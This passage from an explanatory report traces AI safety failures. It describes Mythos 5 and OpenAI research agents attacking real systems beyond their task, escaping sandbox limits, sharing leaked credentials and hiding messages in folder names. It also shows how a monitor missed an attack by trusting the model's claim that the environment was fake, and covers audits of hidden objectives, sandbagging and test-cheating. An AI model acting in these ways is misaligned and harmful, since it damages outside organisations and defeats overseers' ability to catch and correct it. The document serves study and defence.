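A falling rate of a behaviour during training doesn't rule out training as the cause. The average can fall while a few tasks still reward the behaviour, and a behaviour rewarded under one condition can appear under others, as the goblins did. Anthropic also found that the rate of mild biased reasoning in training did not closely match some models' later scores in the simulated scenarios.

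The best lead was that Anthropic had left out training tasks in which a legitimate obstacle made success impossible and a model earned a reward only by accepting failure. The company had early versions of these tasks, and it trained one Mythos 5 model with a few of them and another without. The model without them also had a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. Employees found it much more usable, and its alignment scores were only slightly worse, within the normal variation between training runs, so Anthropic released it.

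Anthropic later tested its decision to drop the tasks by returning to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved midway through reinforcement learning, and continuing training with a broader set of such tasks. The average score for biased reasoning fell from about 5.2 at the checkpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic is now "reasonably confident" that dropping the tasks was a mistake.

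This experiment is the closest any of the three investigations came to a training ablation. It shows that training on more of these tasks would probably have reduced the problem, but it doesn't show where the problem came from. It also doesn't isolate the effect of Anthropic's original decision to drop some tasks, because it used a broader set than the one dropped.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes deliberately training a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating. In simulations, that model broke out of its test environment and attacked other systems. The production models did not behave as badly. The experiment makes it plausible that such tasks contributed to Mythos 5's behaviour, but it can't establish how much.

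It is also hard to show that the repair has worked. When Anthropic recreated the capture-the-flag exercise in simulation, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because their training improved or because they notice they are being tested. Engineers who test a repaired filter don't have this problem, because a filter doesn't behave better when it is being tested.

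### What made the goblins traceable

OpenAI could trace the goblins more easily because it had a word to count, a labelled condition in which the word was common, and stored training outputs to compare.

A text search can find every use of "goblin", but no single word identifies sycophancy, because "great idea" may be flattery in one conversation and a fair judgment in another. Detecting biased reasoning requires a grader that understands the situation, and the grader's errors matter a great deal when the behaviour is rare. Suppose an excuse occurs in 250 of a million training episodes, or 0.025%. A grader that finds all 250 but wrongly flags 1% of the other episodes produces about 10,000 false alarms, so only one flag in 41 is real.

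OpenAI then used the Nerdy label to identify which part of the training to suspect. In the GPT-4o case, the company had two labelled groups for a while, because only some users received the new version before launch, but it had no measure of sycophancy with which to compare them. Anthropic's incidents involved several models, trained months apart on different mixtures of tasks, so no single condition separated good behaviour from bad.

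Stored outputs were not enough without the other two advantages. Anthropic had hundreds of millions of transcripts, including a complete transcript of the attack, but could not connect the behaviour to a particular reward. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o includes no comparison of stored training outputs.

Anthropic had an easier time with a fault that left a recognisable phrase. The company reports that in February 2026 its staff noticed Mythos Preview writing notes to "the reviewer" during training, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They traced this to other tasks whose prompts did include one. Because they caught the habit during training and had a checkpoint from before the model learned it, they had to discard only three days of training before changing the tasks and resuming.

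### Severity and selective disclosure

Dangerous behaviour may be harder to trace than the goblin habit. Because that habit was harmless, OpenAI could safely leave it in place for months and count how often it appeared across several releases. It had to withdraw the sycophantic GPT-4o within days, which protected users but cut short its chance to observe the fault in normal use. The most harmful behaviours may also be too rare to trace by counting.

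As with the earlier incident reports, the companies chose what to publish. The goblin story was funny and had a clear explanation. Anthropic's account is more surprising because it reports a serious failure without a clear cause, but Anthropic had to notify the organisations its models had broken into, so it could hardly have stayed silent. It has since released the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to let METR, an independent evaluator, investigate all four incidents. Outsiders can use the transcript to check what the model did, but not what happened during its training.

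These cases are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much harder it is to trace faults learned in training than faults in separate parts. The Mythos 5 incident offers a somewhat fairer comparison, because Anthropic investigated both kinds of fault in the same event. It explained the open connection in days but still had no root cause for the model's behaviour six weeks later. Even here the two questions differ in depth, since Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular and could have gone on to ask why neither company had checked.

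The incident also shows how an easily found fault can distract investigators from one that is harder to find. The open connection looked like a sufficient explanation because closing it would have prevented the attack. It was also a less troubling explanation for Anthropic than a reckless model. An investigator who finds a broken part should still ask whether the model behaved acceptably after that part failed.

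## Experiments on finding the faulty part: replays and failure-attribution tests

Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off when Claude Mythos 5 attacked real systems. Because those safeguards are separate programs, the company could later run each one on the transcript to see whether it would have blocked the attack. This kind of replay needs only the transcript and a copy of the safeguard, but nobody can run safety behavior trained into a model separately from the model.

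### Anthropic's replays

Anthropic replayed three of its four incidents. One was the Mythos 5 attack. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was similar to that of its fictional target. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real.

The company tested three kinds of safeguard. Its cyber classifiers block help with hacking. Auto mode, a feature of its coding tool, judges each action an agent proposes before the action runs. An offline monitor uses Claude Opus 4.8 with written instructions to read transcripts afterwards, then applies a filter. The table gives the share of turns or actions that each would have flagged or denied.

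| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber classifiers, reading actions only | Over 40% | Over 40% | Over 40% |
| Auto mode | 66% | 55% | 7% |
| Offline monitor | About 1% | About 50% | Flagged the incident (no share given) |

Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have stopped all three incidents, because a single flag can end a session. They fired within the first 7,000 tokens, while processing the instructions, probably because the instructions described an offensive hacking exercise. They would therefore also have stopped a run of the same exercise that stayed within bounds, which is why Anthropic leaves them off in such tests. Anthropic would have to replay runs that stayed within bounds and compare the flag rates to show that the classifiers can distinguish an attack from a permitted exercise.

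Anthropic concluded that auto mode would have stopped the Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 attacks but not the research model's. The low figure for the research model may come from auto mode's instruction not to block the intended activities of a hacking exercise. Engineers could test this quickly by deleting that instruction and running the transcript again.

The percentages don't measure the chance of stopping an attack, because auto mode gives the agent a reason for each denial and the agent can then try something else. If each attempt had an independent 66% chance of denial, at least one of five attempts would get through about 87% of the time. The real risk is probably lower. In a few resampled runs, Mythos 5 mostly made simple changes and auto mode denied the new actions too, and three denials in a row prompt a question to the user. The recorded actions alone aren't enough to estimate how much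 lower the risk is.

The offline monitor would probably have missed the Mythos 5 attack, the most serious of the three. The model's reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated, and the monitor, which read that reasoning, treated the activity as permitted. When engineers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the share of flagged actions rose from about 1% to about 50%. This test both located and confirmed the cause of the monitor's miss, whereas Anthropic searched for the root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning without finding it. The test doesn't explain why Opus 4.8 accepted the claim that the environment was simulated, which is a question about that model's training.

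Always hiding the reasoning from the monitor would be a bad fix, because the research model's actions and results alone did not trigger a flag. The monitor caught the attack only because the model's reasoning described the harm it had done. To catch all three incidents, an operator would have had to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and respond to a flag from either version, which would also have produced more false alarms.

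After the incidents, Anthropic built another classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment and blocks them as they happen. It reliably catches the recorded behaviour, but its designers already knew what that behaviour looked like, so an escape they had never seen would be a better test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran similar tests after a larger incident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, inside isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. They installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted internally.

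According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents in training began leaving one another notes in Artifactory in May and found a flaw that made the service send internet requests for them. OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in early July after heavy agent activity caused an outage. By 8 July, agents had found new flaws and were again exchanging messages, now hidden in folder names. On 10 July, one agent found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed, and shared them with the rest. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, mostly looking for answers to their test. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of the activity, though GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

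OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Its product safeguards had not been running during the test, so it tried them afterwards. In preliminary experiments described in OpenAI's technical report, a second model that reviews risky actions before they run would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each recording tested. The company's cyber classifiers would have flagged the agents' work as unsafe, but this result has the same weakness as Anthropic's because ExploitGym consists of hacking tasks. OpenAI also found that its chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

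In another experiment, OpenAI ran new ExploitGym tests on the models with the system prompt and surrounding software from its products. The rate at which the models compromised systems outside the task fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. This is strong evidence that the setting mattered. But OpenAI changed the prompt and the software together, so the result doesn't show which helped.

The result for the chain-of-thought monitors is less impressive because OpenAI tested the monitoring system in use by late August. During the investigation, the company had improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour, so the version available in early July might have done worse.

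A replay also can't show that anyone would have acted on an alert. In late May, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the July outage did not understand its significance. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI has since told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

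### Replaying the agent as well as the check

Engineers can rerun a classifier on the same text. Rerunning an agent is harder because they also have to restore the files, services and other conditions it was working with.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how often runs restored from a snapshot differ from the original run. They saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes fail at random. They replaced the model with a fixed script, so any difference between runs had to come from the environment. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always agreed, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when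 a tool would fail. Once they saved that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

An engineer who checked only whether repeated replays agreed would therefore have trusted an incorrect replay. The errors never changed the script's final score, and their effect on real agents is unknown. Anthropic's resampling of the Mythos 5 attack was an even looser reconstruction, because in the longer continuations a Claude model simulated the results of each action.

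Editing the agent's history can also create a situation that could never have occurred. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file by mistake and later sends the customer a false report. To test whether the deletion led to the false report, engineers might remove the deletion from the agent's record and run the agent again without restoring the file. The file would then be missing even though the record shows no deletion.

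### Assigning blame from a log

Engineers often have to decide what to rerun by reading a log. Nushi and colleagues noted in their study of the photo-captioning system that errors can grow or disappear as they pass through later components. A faulty component can therefore look sound if a later one corrects its mistakes. Researchers have since tested whether language models can find the faulty part in logs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles pass work to one another.

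*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known test, Who&When, which is built from 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer research questions. Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the agent and step responsible for each failure, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. They looked for the decisive error, which is one that would have turned the failure into a success if it had been corrected and the later actions adjusted to match. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts.

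GPT-4o named the faulty agent 53.5% of the time when it read the whole log at once. It found the faulty step most often when it read the log one step at a time, but only in 14.2% of cases. When it read the whole log at once, it found the faulty step in about 13% of the shorter logs, compared with 19% for random guessing. In logs of more than 90 steps, every method scored close to zero.

The methods were more accurate across many failures than on individual ones. In the system with the longest logs, all three correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An operator might therefore learn from many failures which part to improve, without knowing what caused any particular failure.

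Such totals should be compared with how often each part had the chance to fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a safety test for agents in which 84.6% of the tasks delivered the attack through responses from outside services. They found that 84.9% of successful attacks had arrived that way, which is nearly the same share, so this figure alone isn't a good reason to distrust those services.

Poor logs explain some of the low accuracy. Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates that developers can't reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. The paper's benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with complete records and systems that can be rerun. The table shows how well an AI investigator did with different amounts of information.

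| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Full record | 66% | 30% |
| Full record and the ability to rerun the system | 67% | 33% |

Removing only the inputs cut accuracy in finding the faulty step from 30% to 19%, which is a strong argument for storing the text that each check received. Rerunning the system added only three percentage points. This may be because the investigator used the log to choose which steps to suspect before rerunning the system from them, so it could easily miss a cause it had not suspected. The investigator also had the correct answer to each task. Without that answer, it found the right step in 27.6% of cases, even with reruns.

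Newer methods improve on these results. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on a language model's internal activity while the model processed 1,496 failed and 1,044 successful runs. The network ranks the steps in a run by how likely each is to be the root cause. It beat every method they compared it with on four benchmarks, including TraceElephant, and led by 5.65 and 9.19 percentage points on the two parts of Who&When. Since Who&When has only 184 failures, even the larger lead amounts to fewer than 17 cases. An engineer can use the ranking to decide which steps to check first, but it doesn't include a reason for suspecting them.

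Finding the faulty step is difficult partly because a mistake makes later steps look faulty too, which *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) calls "downstream contamination". Researchers can be surer of the right answer if they plant the error themselves. According to *CatchBench* (2026), a larger version of Who&When has 12,326 runs with planted errors. Real failures are often less clear-cut. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Kim and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 logs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one.

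Benchmarks with one correct answer make language models look worse at finding the faulty step than they are, according to In and colleagues. When they compared ranked lists of suspect steps, the models matched the experts far better than chance. The criticism is fair, but the experts could mark as many steps as they liked, so some of their disagreement may have been about how bad an error must be to count rather than what caused the failure.

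These benchmarks mostly involve wrong answers and unfinished tasks, not safety failures, and many of the models tested are now old. They also don't compare separate parts with end-to-end training. Still, they are evidence that a system of separate parts may not be easy to diagnose from its logs. A guardrail pipeline should be easier to diagnose than a team of agents because it has fewer steps and most of its checks return a simple verdict, but even with only two checks, it can be unclear which one was at fault.

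### When two checks miss the same reply

Suppose the pharmacy chain collects 1,000 conversations in which its assistant wrote a harmful reply, and replays them through each check separately. The input check misses 200 (20%) and the output check misses 100 (10%). A harmful reply reaches the customer only when both checks miss the conversation. If their errors are independent, this happens in 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, or 20 conversations. If the input check misses every conversation that the output check misses, it happens in 10%, or 100 conversations.

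Most real pairs of checks probably fall between these extremes. For miss rates a and b, the joint miss rate is ab + ρ√(a(1 − a)b(1 − b)), where ρ is the correlation between the two checks' errors. Here that equals 0.02 + 0.12ρ, so a correlation of 0.25 raises the joint rate from 2% to 5%. The pharmacy's checks use the same guard model and policy, so they are likely to share errors. OpenAI's technical report recommends "multiple, overlapping, and independent security controls" for each security objective. Anthropic's offline monitor lacked this independence because it relied on the same mistaken reasoning as the model it monitored.

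Overlap between the two checks' errors can also make a working check look broken. In live use, the output check sees only the 200 harmful conversations that the input check let through. It misses 20 of these if the errors are independent and 100 if they fully overlap. With full overlap, its miss rate in the company's logs would be 50%, compared with 10% in testing, even though the check is unchanged. Replaying all 1,000 conversations through both checks would reveal the overlap, which isn't visible in the live log because conversations blocked by the input check never reach the output check.

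When a single harmful reply gets past both the input check and the output check, correcting either verdict would prevent the harm, so both errors are decisive. Who&When's rule assigns responsibility to the input check because it comes first. Under TraceElephant's rule, a later component is responsible if its job was to catch the mistake, which points to the output check. The two rules therefore assign responsibility differently for the same events. An ablation doesn't help to choose between the checks, because the reply gets through with either one removed.

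*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides responsibility using Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each part's contribution over every possible order. In this case, whichever check the engineers correct first prevents the harm, and correcting the other adds nothing. Each check therefore gets half the blame, which is fair but doesn't tell the company which one to repair.

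Suppose that, of 1,000 conversations that should be blocked, the input check misses 200 and the output check misses 100. If the errors are independent, 2% of the conversations get past both checks, and halving either check's misses lowers that to 1%. If the errors fully overlap, 10% get past both, and halving the output check's misses lowers that to 5%. Halving the input check's misses might not lower it at all, because the 100 conversations it newly catches could be ones that the output check was already blocking.

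## Experiments that trace trained-in behaviour to data, rewards and internal features

When the system prompt doesn't explain a harmful reply, such as the pharmacy assistant's advice to hide a sleeping pill in food, engineers have to look for the cause in the model's training. Some research tools search the training data for examples that made the reply more likely. Others examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. Researchers have tested several of these tools on models with faults they planted themselves, so they could check the results against a known cause.

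### From an output back to the training data

An influence function estimates how much each training example raised or lowered the probability of a particular output. Retraining the model without each example in turn would cost far too much, so the function estimates what would have happened if the example had counted slightly more in training. The weights would have ended up in a slightly different place, and the output would have become more or less likely. For a training example z and a reply y to prompt x, the estimate is:

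∇log p(y | x) · H⁻¹ ∇log p(z)

Here ∇log p(z) is the direction to move the weights to make the example more probable, and ∇log p(y | x) is the corresponding direction for the reply. H is the curvature of the training loss, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from their trained values. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks movements that would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data.

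In a hypothetical model with two weights, the curvature is 1 for the first weight and 10 for the second, and the direction for the reply is (2, 1). A training example with the direction (1, 0) has an influence of 2 × 1 / 1 = 2, and one with the direction (0, 4) has an influence of 1 × 4 / 10 = 0.4. Without dividing by the curvature, their scores would be 2 and 4, and an engineer would look at the wrong example first.

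A real model has billions of weights, and H has an entry for every pair of them, so engineers have to approximate H. They also need a separate gradient for every example they want to rank. The estimate is most reliable for small changes and may be badly wrong about the effect of removing a whole dataset. For reinforcement learning, the company must also have stored the model's outputs and their rewards. Engineers can therefore use high scores to choose which examples to investigate, but they still have to retrain the model without those examples to confirm the cause.

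### Directions in activations

Researchers can also look for the way a model represents a concept such as honesty. They write pairs of prompts that differ mainly in that respect, record the activations for both sets and subtract the averages:

v = mean(h | honest) − mean(h | dishonest)

To test whether the direction v affects behaviour, researchers add it to the activation h at a chosen layer while the model is running, so that h becomes h + αv, where α sets the strength. This is called steering. If steering with v makes the model more honest and steering with a random direction of the same length doesn't, that is good evidence that v influences honesty, but it doesn't show that v caused a particular lie.

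Steering can also mislead an investigator. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator tools for finding behaviours they had planted in other models. The investigator found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only converse with the model, but in 22.3% when it could also compare normal replies with replies steered towards honesty. The steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on those.

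### Comparing a model before and after training

If a fault appeared after a particular round of training, engineers can run the old and new models on the same text and take the difference between their activations. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) describe one version in *How to train your model organism*. They record both models' activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens of each of 10,000 passages of ordinary web text. They average the differences at each token position and use another tool to turn each average into 20 candidate words. A language model then counts how many of the words relate to what the new model learned. The passages have nothing to do with the training, so any related words must come from the change in the weights.

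Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly in general. For example, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after training on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) made a more detailed comparison of the model before and after such training. It used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks each activation into a small number of recurring features. People can often label a feature by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

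Several of the features that had grown stronger were associated with villainous characters. One "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. Steering towards it made a model behave worse, and steering away from it made a misaligned model behave better. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also largely restored good behaviour. The toxic persona feature explains how training on bad code could lead to bad advice about something else, but the researchers already knew which data had caused the problem because they had chosen it. An engineer who starts with the bad advice would still have to trace the feature back to the data.

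The comparison is easiest when the new training had one narrow purpose. Production models learn many things in a single round of training, as GPT-4o did in its sycophantic update, so a simple average of the differences would probably mix the fault with hundreds of intended changes.

### Turning activations into text

Anthropic's investigation of Mythos 5 used natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues built the tool from two copies of the model under study (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026). The first copy writes a short explanation of an activation, and the second reconstructs the activation from the explanation alone. Training adjusts both copies to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation and its reconstruction. The reconstructions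 in the paper captured 60% to 80% of the variation in activations.

That formula doesn't reward true statements. The researchers first train both copies on readable summaries, which keeps the explanations in English, but the explanations still contain many false details. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named a source the passage never mentioned. General themes were more often right than specific details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring tokens. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) adds that an accurate reconstruction doesn't show that an explanation matches what the model is sensitive to.

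The tool has nevertheless helped trace one fault to training data. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case the user had mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to be the trigger, since the explanations referred to Russian before the word appeared and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The explanations suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they found such examples when they searched the data.

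In this investigation, researchers traced a strange reply to a specific defect in the training data, even though they had no distinctive word like "goblin" to count. They did not report retraining the model without the faulty examples, so the cause they found is very plausible but not fully confirmed.

Researchers can test an explanation by editing it. They reconstruct an activation from the original text and another from the edited text, then steer the model with the difference Δ:

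h → h + α‖h‖ · Δ / ‖Δ‖

In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse, the model switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the explanation to describe a penalty for even numbers, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did with random steering. This supports the idea that the promised reward had influenced the answer.

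### What the tool added to the Mythos 5 investigation

Anthropic wanted to know whether Mythos 5 believed its own statements that the internet was simulated. The model described its surroundings as simulated at 234 of its actions. At 44 of these (19%), the activation explanations described something as real, although the model's written reasoning expressed no doubt about the simulation. A second tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. Words of doubt such as "perhaps" scored slightly higher than usual at 11.6% of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in similar sentences that didn't.

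Anthropic was right to treat these results as weak evidence. Some of the 44 cases could be errors by the tool, and the difference of 3.4 percentage points is small. The explanations also described the model as "building a justification for continuing" in some of its answers to follow-up questions, but the model was arguing for continuing in those answers, so the tool may simply have described the text.

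Anthropic ran a useful comparison on its unreleased research model, which had also attacked real systems. The model said in 225 answers that it would not attack a real target, but it continued with the task in 210 of them. The explanations consistently suggested rationalisation in 10 of those 210 answers and in none of the answers where the model acknowledged that the target was real and stopped. If Anthropic took the answers where the model stopped from the remaining 15, the comparison is weak, because a group of 15 would contain no examples about half the time even if rationalisation were equally common in both groups.

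A further experiment suggests that activation explanations are poorly suited to finding the cause of a single error. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, 31 multiple-choice questions. A black square marked the correct answer to the first 30 and a wrong answer to the last. When the model got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square and asked again to see whether it had caused the mistake. They then had a language model try to identify the cause from the activation explanation alone. Results improved early in the explanation tool's training but not after that, and design changes that helped with most other tasks did not improve them.

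One possible reason is that activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt. Bazzani and Mossing cite another study in which several activation tools did no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. An engineer who suspects a particular line of the prompt should therefore delete it and rerun the case. Activation explanations are more useful when nobody yet knows which line to suspect.

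It is also impractical to explain every token in a long transcript with a natural language autoencoder. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.7 million explanations of transcripts that involved hidden instructions or concealment. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of the tokens was nearly as likely to produce an explanation about the threat as explaining all of them. A simple ranking based on the structure of the chat usually chose better tokens than signals from the model's computation.

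### Auditing games with a known answer

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran the first well-known test of these tools on a hidden fault, a game described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit errors in reward models, the models that score replies during training. They first trained it on invented documents about a study listing 52 such errors, including a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason. Four teams, who knew none of this, had to find out what was wrong with the model.

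The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The game supports the view that developers can trace trained-in faults that outsiders can't. It doesn't show how much the internal tools contributed, because the training data included documents that described the fault.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later repeated the task with AI agents as the investigators. Agents with the activation-to-text tool could find the objective without any training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Agents that could search only the first stage of training data, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could search all of it. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault came from later training and looked mainly there.

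*AuditBench* is a much larger test, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to Russia. Sheshadri and colleagues trained every model not to admit its behaviour. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, which could write 25,000 tokens per run and then make ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
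|---|---|
| Conversation only | 35.5% |
| Conversation and text completion with varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Conversation and generated user messages with varied prompts | 53.2% |
| Conversation and forced openings to replies, with varied prompts | 51.6% |
| Conversation and summaries of earlier automated tests | 30.9% |
| Conversation and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

With the three best tools, a second language model writes a wide range of prompts and the investigator reads the results, without examining activations. Tools that use activations helped in some cases. An activation oracle, as *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes it, is a fine-tuned copy of a model that answers questions about the original's activations. On one model, the investigator identified a planted hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs using conversation alone, eight with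 a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. With two of the prompting tools, the investigator found the same behaviour in 15 of 16 runs.

The results depended heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues had planted the behaviour. Across all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents describing the behaviour, and in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained more strongly not to confess. On models with that stronger training, the activation tools did slightly worse on average than conversation alone.

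Investigators also failed to use good evidence. One model cheated on programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code, and the sparse autoencoder revealed features related to the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and missed the cheating.

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the investigator could name a behaviour. Even after a correct answer, engineers would still have to find the data or reward responsible. The test was also generous in allowing ten guesses. But the investigator was a small model on a tight budget, and a stronger one would probably do better.

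Human investigators have had mixed results as well. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team examined five models to decide which were deliberately underperforming on tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified one correctly. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it got two right. Random guessing would get two or three right on average. An opposing team had deliberately made the game hard by building the models to mislead the investigators.

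Auditors had a much easier task when the models had not been trained to hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had a person and an AI agent work together to examine models that might sabotage Anthropic. The pair identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Because the saboteurs had no training in hiding their behaviour, this result is only weak evidence about models that have been trained to hide it.

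Planted faults may also make the tools seem more or less effective than they are. Wang and colleagues found that the usual way of planting a fault can damage a model's general abilities, which affects what investigators find. They tested the logit lens, which converts a mid-network activation directly into the words it would predict, on 19 altered models. It was better at finding the planted behaviour in models that had kept more general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Narrow training can make other tools seem more effective than they are, because it leaves an unusually clear trace in the activations. Success rates from these games are therefore a poor guide to how often engineers would trace a fault in a production model.

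### Training the model to write a plan

Developers can train a model to record its safety decisions instead of investigating it after a failure. In *AUDITPLAN*, the model writes a short plan before each answer. It labels the request as harmless, an attempt to bypass its safety rules, or an attempt to extract secret information. It then states whether it will answer, refuse or deflect, and lists any constraints. The software can hide the plan from the user and keep it in a log.

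In reinforcement learning, the base reward depends on both the plan and the answer:

| Plan | Answer | Base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Safe | +2.0 |
| Wrong | Safe | −0.5 |
| Correct | Unsafe | −2.0 |
| Wrong | Unsafe | 0 |

A plan that the software can't read earns a base reward of zero. Smaller rewards for safety, helpfulness and format add to this base. This design is meant to stop a model from earning high rewards by refusing every request without recognising which ones are dangerous.

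The method made a three-billion-parameter Qwen model safer. Attacks succeeded 11.6% of the time, compared with 24.0% when the reward was the sum of separate scores for the plan and the answer. The share of harmless requests the model refused fell from 11.0% to 2.0%. With rewards for the answer alone and no plan, attacks succeeded 20.5% of the time and the model refused 15.6% of harmless requests.

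The plan makes some failures easier to diagnose. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant used this method. If the model labelled the sleeping-pill question harmless in its plan, it failed to recognise the danger, and the developers could add similar questions to its training. If it planned to refuse but gave the advice anyway, it failed to follow its plan. The software could catch this second failure by comparing the plan with the answer and substituting a standard refusal, which would add a separate check to the trained-in safeguard.

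The record is far from complete, however. The three-billion-parameter model wrote a valid plan 83% of the time, labelled the threat correctly 72% of the time, and gave an answer that matched the planned action 80% of the time. When the model mislabels a request, the plan doesn't explain why, so investigators still have to look for the cause in its training.

*AUDITPLAN* claims only that the plan and the answer agree more often, not that the plan is faithful to the model's internal workings. Its reward scheme could also make plans misleading. When the model gives an unsafe answer, it gets a higher base reward for a wrong plan (0) than for a correct one (−2.0). Training could therefore teach it to write plans that fit its unsafe answers, much as some guard models write reasons to fit verdicts they have already reached. An investigator would then see an apparent failure to recognise danger when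 the real problem was something else.

Developers could test this easily because the plan comes before the answer. They could change "answer" to "refuse" in a recorded plan, let the model continue from there and count how often it refuses. If the answers rarely changed, the plan would be a poor guide to their cause.

### Why a repair is hard to confirm

Even after engineers find the likely cause of a trained-in fault, they have to show that more training has removed the fault in general, not just in the cases they tested. Anthropic's experiments show that how well a fix generalises depends heavily on the kind of training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on several kinds of material. Examples that closely resembled a test of misbehaviour improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. Training a model to advise people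 on ethical dilemmas nearly eliminated its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas, even though advising is very different from acting.

An engineer who saw only the test scores might think that both kinds of training had worked. The problem persisted in December 2026, when Jack Lindsey, writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts.

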